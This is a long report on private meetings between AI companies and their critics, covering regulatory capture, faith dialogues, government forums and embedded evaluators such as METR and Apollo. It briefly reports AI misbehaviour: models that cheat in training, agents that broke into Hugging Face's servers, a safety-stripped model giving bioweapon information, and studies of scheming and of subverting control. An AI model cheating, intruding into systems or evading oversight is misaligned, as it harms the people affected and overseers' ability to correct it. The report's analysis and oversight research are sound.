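The tests can also reveal co-optation that nobody noticed at the time. In Egypt, Tamarod, a youth movement that had grown out of the protests of 2011, supported the army's overthrow of an elected president in 2013. It later approved when the new rulers banned the April 6 Youth Movement, which had helped to organise the original protests. Holdo treats this as real co-optation, because Tamarod could no longer criticise the army without condemning its own choice.

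### How AI companies influence policy

Companies can also win over the officials who are supposed to regulate them, which political scientists call regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three are true of AI. A similar knowledge gap exists in private dialogues, where guests often depend on the company for their facts.

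The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, for which Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how industry influences American policy. The counts below show how many experts named each channel of influence, with an illustration of how each could work when a developer meets its critics.

| Channel | Experts who named it | How it could work in a private dialogue |
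|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | The company chooses which risks to discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | It cites the meeting when it lobbies against a bill |
| Academic capture | 10 | Guests depend on it for grants or access to models |
| Information management | 9 | It shows guests favourable test results and withholds others |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Guests defer to famous researchers or enjoy their company |
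| Media capture | 7 | Reporters describe the event as the company does |

The experts mainly feared that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The counts show which channels experts noticed, not how much each one changed policy. Advocacy may rank high partly because companies have to disclose some of their lobbying but don't have to register dinners. With only seventeen experts, the difference between nine mentions and seven also doesn't mean much.

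Cultural capture is the hardest kind to detect. It needs no payment, because officials or critics come to see a problem as the industry does. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) gives the example of executives from companies such as OpenAI and Hugging Face who offered the US Congress industry-friendly interpretations of AI's risks. It also suggests that experts with large social media followings may sway policymakers through their popularity, but says researchers still need to study how this works.

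A critic who has absorbed a company's view of the world may still pass the tests described earlier, because they may be unpaid, criticise the company in public, and sincerely give good reasons for changing their mind. A better clue is which questions the critic has stopped asking. For example, a campaigner who used to ask whether a company should build a more powerful model at all may now ask only how it should test the model. New evidence might justify the change, but the campaigner should be able to explain why the first question no longer matters.

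Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research, and better access to policymakers for civil society. These measures would also help critics in private dialogues. A campaign group with its own engineer can ask for test results the company left out and has less reason to be grateful for the ones it was shown.

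## Private meetings between AI companies and their critics

Private meetings between AI companies and their critics have rarely led to a change that an outsider can trace. At Anthropic, the best evidence of influence comes from one experiment and from a document that outsiders reviewed before publication. The company's best-known meeting, its two days with Christian leaders in March 2026, does not seem to have influenced either.

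### Anthropic and the Christian leaders

Fifteen Christian scholars met at least four of Anthropic's staff in a San Francisco boardroom on the afternoon of 30 March and all of the next day. Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, describes the meeting in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. The guests had agreed to the Chatham House Rule. Bryan (2026), in *Anthropic asks Catholic voices to weigh in*, names three Catholic guests who have spoken publicly: Brian Patrick Green, who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University; Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame; and Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest and former technology executive.

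The group discussed what Claude should tell a user who is close to self-harm. In an earlier discussion elsewhere, a Catholic had suggested reminding such people that they are children of God and can find a way back, while a Buddhist had blamed attachment and said that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to combine the two views, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that. The guests also heard about messages in which Claude, after failing at a task, called itself broken and said it had uninstalled itself.

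Guests had good reason to wonder whether Anthropic wanted political allies. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government had responded by barring its contractors from using the company's technology, a decision Anthropic was fighting in court. According to The Washington Post, Trump's allies also accused the company of supporting regulations that would hurt smaller firms.

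Green told Scientific American that the meeting was not "ethics washing", because religious thinkers would quickly spot insincerity and the backlash would be hard to recover from. But the guests who vouched for Anthropic had all accepted its invitation, and the researchers they met could be sincere while the company changed nothing. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubted that it makes sense to try to work out whether executives mean what they say. She suggested looking instead at what they do and what their business model rewards.

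Nobody has traced a change in Claude's guidelines to the March meeting. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026), Anthropic reported talks with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but said only that it hoped these might influence Claude's constitution and training. Cootsona was not sure what influence would look like. He concluded that there is no single room where people make the decisions about AI, and that the result would be uncertain even if Anthropic took all of his group's advice.

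Anthropic did test one idea from the wider series. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character, participants kept returning to how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions, and misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. The researchers were still working out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to call the tool.

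This is an unusually clear case of transfer, because Anthropic names the kind of meeting, the idea and the result. But the only account comes from the company, which gave no figures and did not say whether the version of Claude that customers use has the tool.

Religious advisers probably had more influence before March. Anthropic published the current form of Claude's constitution in January 2026, and two of the 15 outsiders it thanked for reviewing the text were Catholic clergy, McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe, a Vatican official (Willison 2026). The Atlantic counts three Catholic contributors, including a theologian. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that the text is the final authority on its vision for Claude, so even a one-paragraph change prompted by an outsider would have mattered.

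The list of names doesn't show what any of them changed. An earlier version had leaked some weeks before, so readers could compare the two versions but not tell from them who had asked for which changes.

McGuire has since made a suggestion whose influence outsiders could look for. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told him that a model that cheats in training may conclude that it is a bad character and then behave worse in other ways. McGuire proposed teaching Claude the Catholic idea of mercy, in which good people can sin and be forgiven, because people behave better when they have some hope of forgiveness. In April 2026, The Atlantic reported that Olah was considering whether to use the idea in training or in a later constitution.

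Even if the idea appears there, McGuire may deserve only part of the credit. The January text already asked Claude to take responsibility for its mistakes without excessive anxiety. Anthropic's researchers had also found in 2025 that telling a model that cheating was acceptable in a particular exercise largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading. McGuire may have given the researchers a better explanation of a remedy they already had.

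The guests' independence is harder to judge. Anthropic invited Cootsona by email and found Green through a friend of a friend, after asking for suggested names. None of the guests who have spoken publicly seems to have sued the company or campaigned against it, so the meeting did not test whether Anthropic would listen to hostile people.

McGuire has become one of Anthropic's warmer defenders. In Crux's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026), he said that about 60 of perhaps 100 specialists in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, were at the company. A total of 100 seems far too low, since many universities also have such researchers. He added that he was not trying to whitewash the company's wealth.

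### The Vatican and Silicon Valley

The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work* traces the Vatican's private talks with technology executives to a 2016 conference in California, where LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and other executives asked a French priest, Éric Salobir, how to contact the Vatican. The first meeting took place in the library of a religious order in Rome, next to the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva. The annual Minerva Dialogues are named after the church.

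The talks have no website and run under the Chatham House Rule. According to Religion News Service's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say*, this protects guests who don't want to tie their companies to the Catholic brand. Guests have included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft. The Atlantic notes that neither has said much about attending, so at least some guests did not come for the publicity.

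The talks raised questions that some of the guests had not considered. Hoffman remembers suggesting at one meeting that AI might eventually sentence criminals better than human judges do. A Catholic participant asked whether people have a right to be judged by other people. Green, who has taken part in the dialogues, was cautious about whether companies act on such conversations. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*, he said that it depends on the individuals involved and their organisations' culture, and that it often comes down to profit. None of the accounts names a product that a company changed because of the dialogues.

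The clearest influence went from the companies to the Church. Bishop Tighe told The Irish Times that the executives had come to warn the Vatican about a technology that was developing faster than they had expected. Around 2018, Pope Francis asked him to keep up the contacts. Tighe's department helped write a Vatican document on AI in 2025, and Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to the subject in May 2026. The Church would surely have commented on AI after ChatGPT appeared even without these meetings, but by then it had senior officials who had been discussing the subject for years.

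Companies can also use these contacts for lobbying. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), which summarised a Politico report, executives from Google, Amazon and Meta visited Rome shortly before the encyclical. They met the pope briefly and then spent several hours at the French embassy with a senior Vatican official. Salobir, who had founded the Minerva Dialogues, guided the delegation.

Leo still wrote that AI should be "disarmed", meaning freed from the assumption that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. If the companies wanted an uncritical encyclical, they did not get one, though nobody outside the Vatican knows whether an earlier draft was harsher. The Church also has a reason to hold back. The Atlantic points out that strong criticism could threaten its relationship with the industry.

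Anthropic was the only AI company with a speaker at the encyclical's launch. Critics told the Vatican that this amounted to giving the company an award. An official answered that there was only one place for a company, and that choosing one did not mean rejecting the others. The Vatican remained free to criticise Anthropic, but it had given the company better publicity than it could have bought through advertising.

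### The Faith-AI Covenant

The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities held the first Faith-AI Covenant roundtable in New York in April 2026. International Business Times UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* identifies the alliance's partner as Joanna Shields, a British peer who runs the technology firm Precognition and used to work for Google and Facebook. Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives. The religious guests came from Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Jewish, Greek Orthodox and Mormon organisations, among others. Scientific American describes a late-April meeting, with a similar mix of faiths, as part of Anthropic's own outreach. This may be the same meeting.

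Shields wants the talks to produce a set of norms that companies will follow, and the organisers plan further roundtables in other countries. The first meeting had not yet produced a proposal that companies could accept or refuse. *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, an Associated Press story in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that it was unclear how much companies act on what they hear from faith leaders.

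The guests may also find it hard to agree with one another. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who attended, said that religious communities see priorities differently. If the faiths can agree only on very general principles, companies will be able to sign them without changing anything.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, thought such efforts were a distraction at best. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that the efforts assume companies will build these systems. Judging by guests' accounts, the Anthropic meeting had the same limit, since it covered how Claude should behave but not whether the company should train a more powerful successor.

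### The Senate's closed forums

Governments can invite critics whom a company would leave out. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, and three colleagues held nine private AI Insight Forums. At the first, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other executives met with union leaders, civil rights campaigners and researchers, including Chowdhury.

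Senators could listen but could not question the guests aloud. Josh Hawley, a Republican, stayed away and objected that the biggest technology companies were advising Congress in private. The organisers published many of the guests' written statements, but the public could not hear the debate.

Although the meeting was closed, one argument from it leaked. Tristan Harris, a campaigner, told attendees that his team had spent $800 removing the safety controls from one of Meta's models, which then explained how to make a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could find such information on the internet. Closed meetings should allow this kind of confrontation, but this one might have been more useful on the record, where other experts could have checked both claims.

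In May 2024, the four senators published a roadmap that asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence and left most of the rules to the Senate's committees. The AI Now Institute and other civil society groups published a shadow report the same month, arguing that the senators had put the industry's interests first and proposed too few enforceable protections. The guests' presence at the forums had not silenced critics. But Congress has still passed no general law on the most advanced AI, and nobody can trace a rule to what a critic said in those forums.

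### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice describes how they can meet them. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write the code. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals took part between September 2024 and July 2025 and could comment on three successive drafts.

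The companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the experts. In April 2025, two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. They said civil society groups could often do little in the large online meetings except vote on which questions the experts should answer.

Separate workshops made some sense because only the companies could say what a safety test would cost them or whether their engineers could run it. The Commission also wanted them to sign. But the workshops also gave the companies a chance to argue for weaker rules without critics there to object.

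Because the experts published their drafts, outsiders could at least see what changed. The third draft, for example, moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that companies had to assess to an optional list. Campaigners protested, but the final code kept it off the compulsory list. The workshops may not have caused the change, because the American government was also pressing the EU to relax its rules. The drafts are still better evidence than anyone has about Anthropic's constitution, where the public has seen the result but none of the reviewers' comments.

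The final code is probably the most substantial result of any process in this section. Most of the leading American developers signed it, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. It matters more than a voluntary promise because the duties behind it are law, and a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies.

### Dumfries House and the White House

Two meetings in September 2026 included more powerful people and fewer known critics. On 17 September, King Charles III hosted senior industry figures at Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity. The Associated Press article *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026) names Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and Britain's AI minister. The palace also expected someone from Anthropic.

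The king asked whether the world needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late" and asked his guests to consider the principles that should guide AI. The transcript of his opening remarks is the most informative public record of the meeting, and no company decision can be traced to that day. A photograph caption mentions "thought leaders" among the guests, so some critics may have attended, but the reported names include no union or campaign group.

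Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies for lunch at the White House on 29 September. The day before, Gold (2026) predicted in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that executives visiting Washington that week were more likely to be "fêted than reprimanded". Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Zuckerberg had proposed an accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it himself. The president and six companies signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

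The White House meeting therefore produced a text much faster than the Senate or the EU had. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg could write the agreement quickly because the people who would have objected were not there and nobody can enforce it.

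Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that the public was the missing party. She cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. She also notes that the accord seems to approve regular meetings between the companies on safety standards, which antitrust law might otherwise discourage. The head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, attended the signing and disclosed the next morning that his agency was already investigating several signatories.

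A government that controls both an approval and an investigation involving the same companies has considerable power over what they may agree to. Austin suspects that the administration would allow self-regulation it likes and use the threat of enforcement against any joint slowdown. Critics who want a slowdown would need to influence the officials as well as the companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own body to coordinate testing before release and share incident reports. It is modelled on the American financial industry's self-regulator, but Austin points out that a government agency supervises the financial body, while none would supervise the AI companies' version. Critics who want a permanent place in the companies' private talks would do better to seek it in this body than at a lunch.

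### Leaving the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and civil society groups later joined. Unlike a single meeting, it offered regular contact over several years, so members could get to know the companies' staff and work on joint guidelines.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after more than two years as a member. In its resignation letter, it wrote that it had not found that the Partnership changed the companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and its views had increasingly diverged from the Partnership's approach.

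The resignation did not lead to a visible change at any company either, but it was public and specific, so other groups could see what to ask before joining. The Partnership has continued, with some modest results. In 2023 it published guidelines on AI-generated images, video and sound, which OpenAI, TikTok and the human rights group Witness accepted. The guidelines are voluntary, so they fit the pattern of useful work on subjects where the companies had little to lose.

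Applying the three yardsticks to all these cases gives the following results.

| Meetings | Better understanding? | Policy change that outsiders can trace? | Did critics remain independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Christian leaders, March 2026 | Probably, by the guests' accounts | None | Unclear, since the known guests were friendly from the start |
| Minerva Dialogues | Yes, especially at the Vatican | In Church teaching, but not at a company | Mostly, since the encyclical is critical |
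| Faith-AI Covenant | Too early to tell | None | Too early to tell |
| Senate forums | Perhaps among senators | A roadmap, but no general law | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Some, about what companies can do | Yes, a code backed by law | Yes, as the complaint shows |
| Dumfries House | Unknown | None | No known critics attended |
| White House | Unknown | A voluntary accord | No known critics attended |
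| Partnership on AI | Some, among regular members | Voluntary guidelines | Yes, and Access Now left |

### Whether critics should keep talking

Some critics think it is better to stay away from the companies, at least as employees. On 8 October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to resign. His advice was about employment, which brings a salary and a duty of loyalty that a workshop guest does not have. He was still open to dialogue, having helped to write the EU's code alongside the companies' representatives and to convene scientists from China and the West.

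Whether resignations help depends on how the company responds. Suppose a developer has 50 safety researchers and needs 40 to test a new model properly. One resignation would not affect the testing, but 20 would force the company to delay the model or release it with less testing. The company is more likely to delay if a law or a large customer insists on the tests. Without such pressure, the resignations could make the model more dangerous, which is why some people who share Bengio's worries prefer to stay.

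OpenAI has publicly answered this kind of criticism by saying that its controls are improving. When David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, left that autumn and called its culture "broken", the company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Such a reply is difficult for outsiders to assess, but it would be easier if the company named a model it had delayed and the test that model had failed.

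On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it. The organisers also pointed to the company's decision in February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

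Anthropic had defended that decision in February, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but any company could use it at any time. It would be more convincing if Anthropic said which rivals would have to stop before it would, and how it would verify that they had.

Some signatories were safety researchers, and others wanted AI development to go faster. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, for a token salary. His work for xAI doesn't make the statement wrong, but anyone who checks whether a company has captured its critics should also check those critics' ties to its rivals.

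Anthropic says it wants outside critics. At the encyclical's launch, Olah said that every AI company faces commercial and political pressure, and so needs people outside those incentives who are "willing to say hard things". He asked for critics who were earnest and thoughtful. But a company that chooses whom to invite also decides who counts as earnest, and it may not invite people who sign a public statement against it.

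Religious thinkers have had the same argument among themselves. Some Catholics refuse to work with the technology companies at all. Michael Hanby, a professor at the Catholic University of America, worries less about an AI catastrophe than about people becoming less human as they hand over reflection and friendship to chatbots. A meeting about how to improve a chatbot's character would not address his objection.

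Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago told The Atlantic that the companies might manipulate the Church, but that it should "stay in the game" and try to convince them. Salobir considers opposition useless and compares it to disagreeing with the rain. But companies depend on customers, and campaigners have had success in other industries. Loggers in British Columbia, for example, stopped cutting down certain valleys after customers began to refuse their wood.

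McGuire's argument is better. He grew up in Ireland, where people treated anyone who talked to the enemy as an enemy, and he thinks that attitude was mistaken. The British government's secret contacts with the IRA support his view. But the IRA could keep fighting if the talks failed, and the British government knew it, whereas a priest who advises Anthropic can only stop advising it.

Critics who refuse to talk can supply some of the pressure that such guests lack, which is the radical flank effect again. But the two groups have to stay in touch and not treat each other as traitors or extremists. The guests also need something specific to ask for, which most of them in these cases apparently did not have.

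### OpenAI's subpoenas

Critics also have to consider what a company might do to them outside the meeting. In 2025, while OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, its lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

In August, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, at his home. Calvin said it demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill, including any with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that the company had reason to ask who was funding such groups. Some questions were fair, because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request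 to block OpenAI's restructuring, but messages about a state bill had much less to do with the lawsuit.

The subpoenas frightened some recipients, and several people spoke to reporters only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers had then refused to cover his organisation. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that what the company was doing did not seem great, and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

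The subpoenas did not silence everyone. Calvin told his story publicly that October, after California had passed the bill. Nobody has counted the groups that declined a private conversation with OpenAI because of the subpoenas, but it is a reasonable inference that they made critics less willing to talk. The effect is probably strongest among former employees, whose messages to campaigners the company had asked to see, and small groups without lawyers. A campaigner who now receives an invitation from OpenAI has good reason to take fewer notes, although those notes may later be the only proof of what the company promised.

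## What participants may disclose and what the law restricts

How a campaigner can use notes from a private meeting depends first on the terms everyone accepted at the start. The company usually proposes these terms, and guests may not ask what the terms would prevent them from doing later. The law protects some disclosures that a contract forbids. It also prohibits rival companies from making one another some of the promises that critics most want.

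### Five sets of terms

The table runs roughly from the loosest terms to the strictest.

| Terms | What a critic can do afterwards | What a company can safely reveal |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Quote anyone by name and publish notes | Only what it would say in public anyway |
| Chatham House Rule | Repeat the information without naming speakers, their employers or other guests | Problems that several companies share |
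| Agreed readout | Quote the text and hold the company to it | More than it publishes, if both sides keep the rest private |
| Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Speak about anything the contract doesn't cover, and report some wrongdoing to the authorities | Test results and plans for unreleased models |
| Undisclosed meeting | Almost nothing in public | Positions it could not admit to holding, until somebody leaks |

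Organisers can combine these. A company might show its test results under an NDA in the morning and agree a readout in the afternoon.

The exact wording matters even for the Chatham House Rule. The current text lets participants say that they learned something at a private meeting, but a stricter version, given in *The Chatham House Rule*, forbids even that. A union official bound by the stricter version could not explain to members why they should believe a claim from the meeting, which makes the re-entry problem worse.

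A public readout is the best place for a promise, since companies find it easier to break promises made in private. If the text says that an outside laboratory will repeat a safety test by March, a critic can ask about it in April. But either side can reject any sentence, so the company may accept only a statement that the talks were constructive. Critics can reduce this risk by arriving with a draft of the one sentence they need.

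An NDA gives critics the most detail but can stop the person who signs it from speaking publicly. A campaign group could therefore have its engineer sign one and read the results while its director signs nothing and stays free to criticise. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, separates its staff in a similar way and describes six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A small group would struggle to run six levels but could manage two.

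None of these terms binds a court, so a lawyer can subpoena the notes of a confidential meeting as easily as those of a public one.

### METR's access to Anthropic

A company can also show outsiders confidential material and let them publish their conclusions. The outsiders have mostly been professional evaluators, but a campaign group with technical staff could ask for similar terms.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.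 It says some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first big report under METR's closer access. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, starting in August, and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

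Readers got this conclusion without most of the evidence for it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It is hard to call those redactions narrow. METR began the work two months before Anthropic announced the new access, so later reports may be less heavily redacted.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An ordinary NDA is worse for the public, which can't tell whether a signatory is silent because nothing was wrong or because the contract forbids saying so.

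METR's access also let it see where Anthropic's public account was too reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2 and said the overall figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

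Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to give the committee either the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

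Confidential access therefore requires outsiders to trust the evaluator instead of the company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that this isn't good enough. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets readers tell rigorous evaluators from those that are too friendly to the companies. METR's November report falls short of her standard, mainly because of what Anthropic removed.

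Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, although it accepts access and free use of the models. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the company, but an evaluator may still want to please it for fear of losing access.

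These objections are fair about authority. METR cannot stop a launch, and a bank supervisor has legal powers that no invited guest has. But METR did publish conclusions less comfortable than Anthropic's own, and none of the company's religious guests is known to have done that.

A second outsider could check the redactions without making the redacted text public. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that already works with Anthropic, could do the same for the MPs.

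METR accepted weaker terms in a pilot early in 2026. Companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Companies could also withdraw without the public knowing, and METR left out some unflattering claims.

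A right to leave silently can badly distort the results. Suppose an evaluator examines ten companies and finds serious problems at four. If three of those four withdraw, the published report covers seven companies and shows problems at one, or 14 per cent, when the true figure is 40 per cent. If the evaluator could say that three companies had left, readers would at least know that the true number was between one and four.

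### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delays can matter a good deal because a warning about a model is most useful before its release.

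Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against the people who control them, has one of the larger projects. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned or under control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests and sets out the conditions Transluce's staff will work under.

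Apollo used its right within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users. Publishing the clause that defines the assessment's scope would probably settle who is right.

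Before Apollo complained, many safety researchers had told NPR that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but still welcomed the programme, because the assessors are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

Both companies' arrangements are a clear improvement on private talks that nobody can check. The public can now learn, often within weeks, that a company has withheld something or narrowed an investigation, but it still can't see what the company withheld. Critics who negotiate their own access should insist on the right to describe its limits, because describing them reveals no trade secrets and a refusal would itself be informative.

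### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators and critics also learn a lot from talking to a company's staff, who risk more in these conversations than the outsiders do. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

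In an open letter on 8 October, the three fired researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

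OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

Without that detail, outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company can ask someone to talk to an evaluator and still have good reason to object if that person shares more than agreed. But if the policies were as clear as OpenAI says, it is odd that three people whose work involved outsiders misread them.

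Whoever is right about the dismissals, other employees have reason to be careful. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. The researchers are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has measured the effect. Still, an engineer who saw three colleagues lose their jobs would sensibly say less at the next workshop, even under the Chatham House Rule, which protects speakers from outsiders better than from their own employer. A company that wants frank talks could give its staff a written list of subjects they may discuss and promise not to discipline anyone who keeps to it.

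### Exit agreements and whistleblower law

Former employees can be freer to talk, but for years OpenAI restricted them too. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign the agreement, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the equity clause. OpenAI removed the clause and released most former staff from the promise.

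That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding reports of possible breaches of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects campaigners who signed NDAs as well as employees. It would help someone who learned in a private meeting that a company was lying to investors about safety, but not someone who merely thought its tests were poor.

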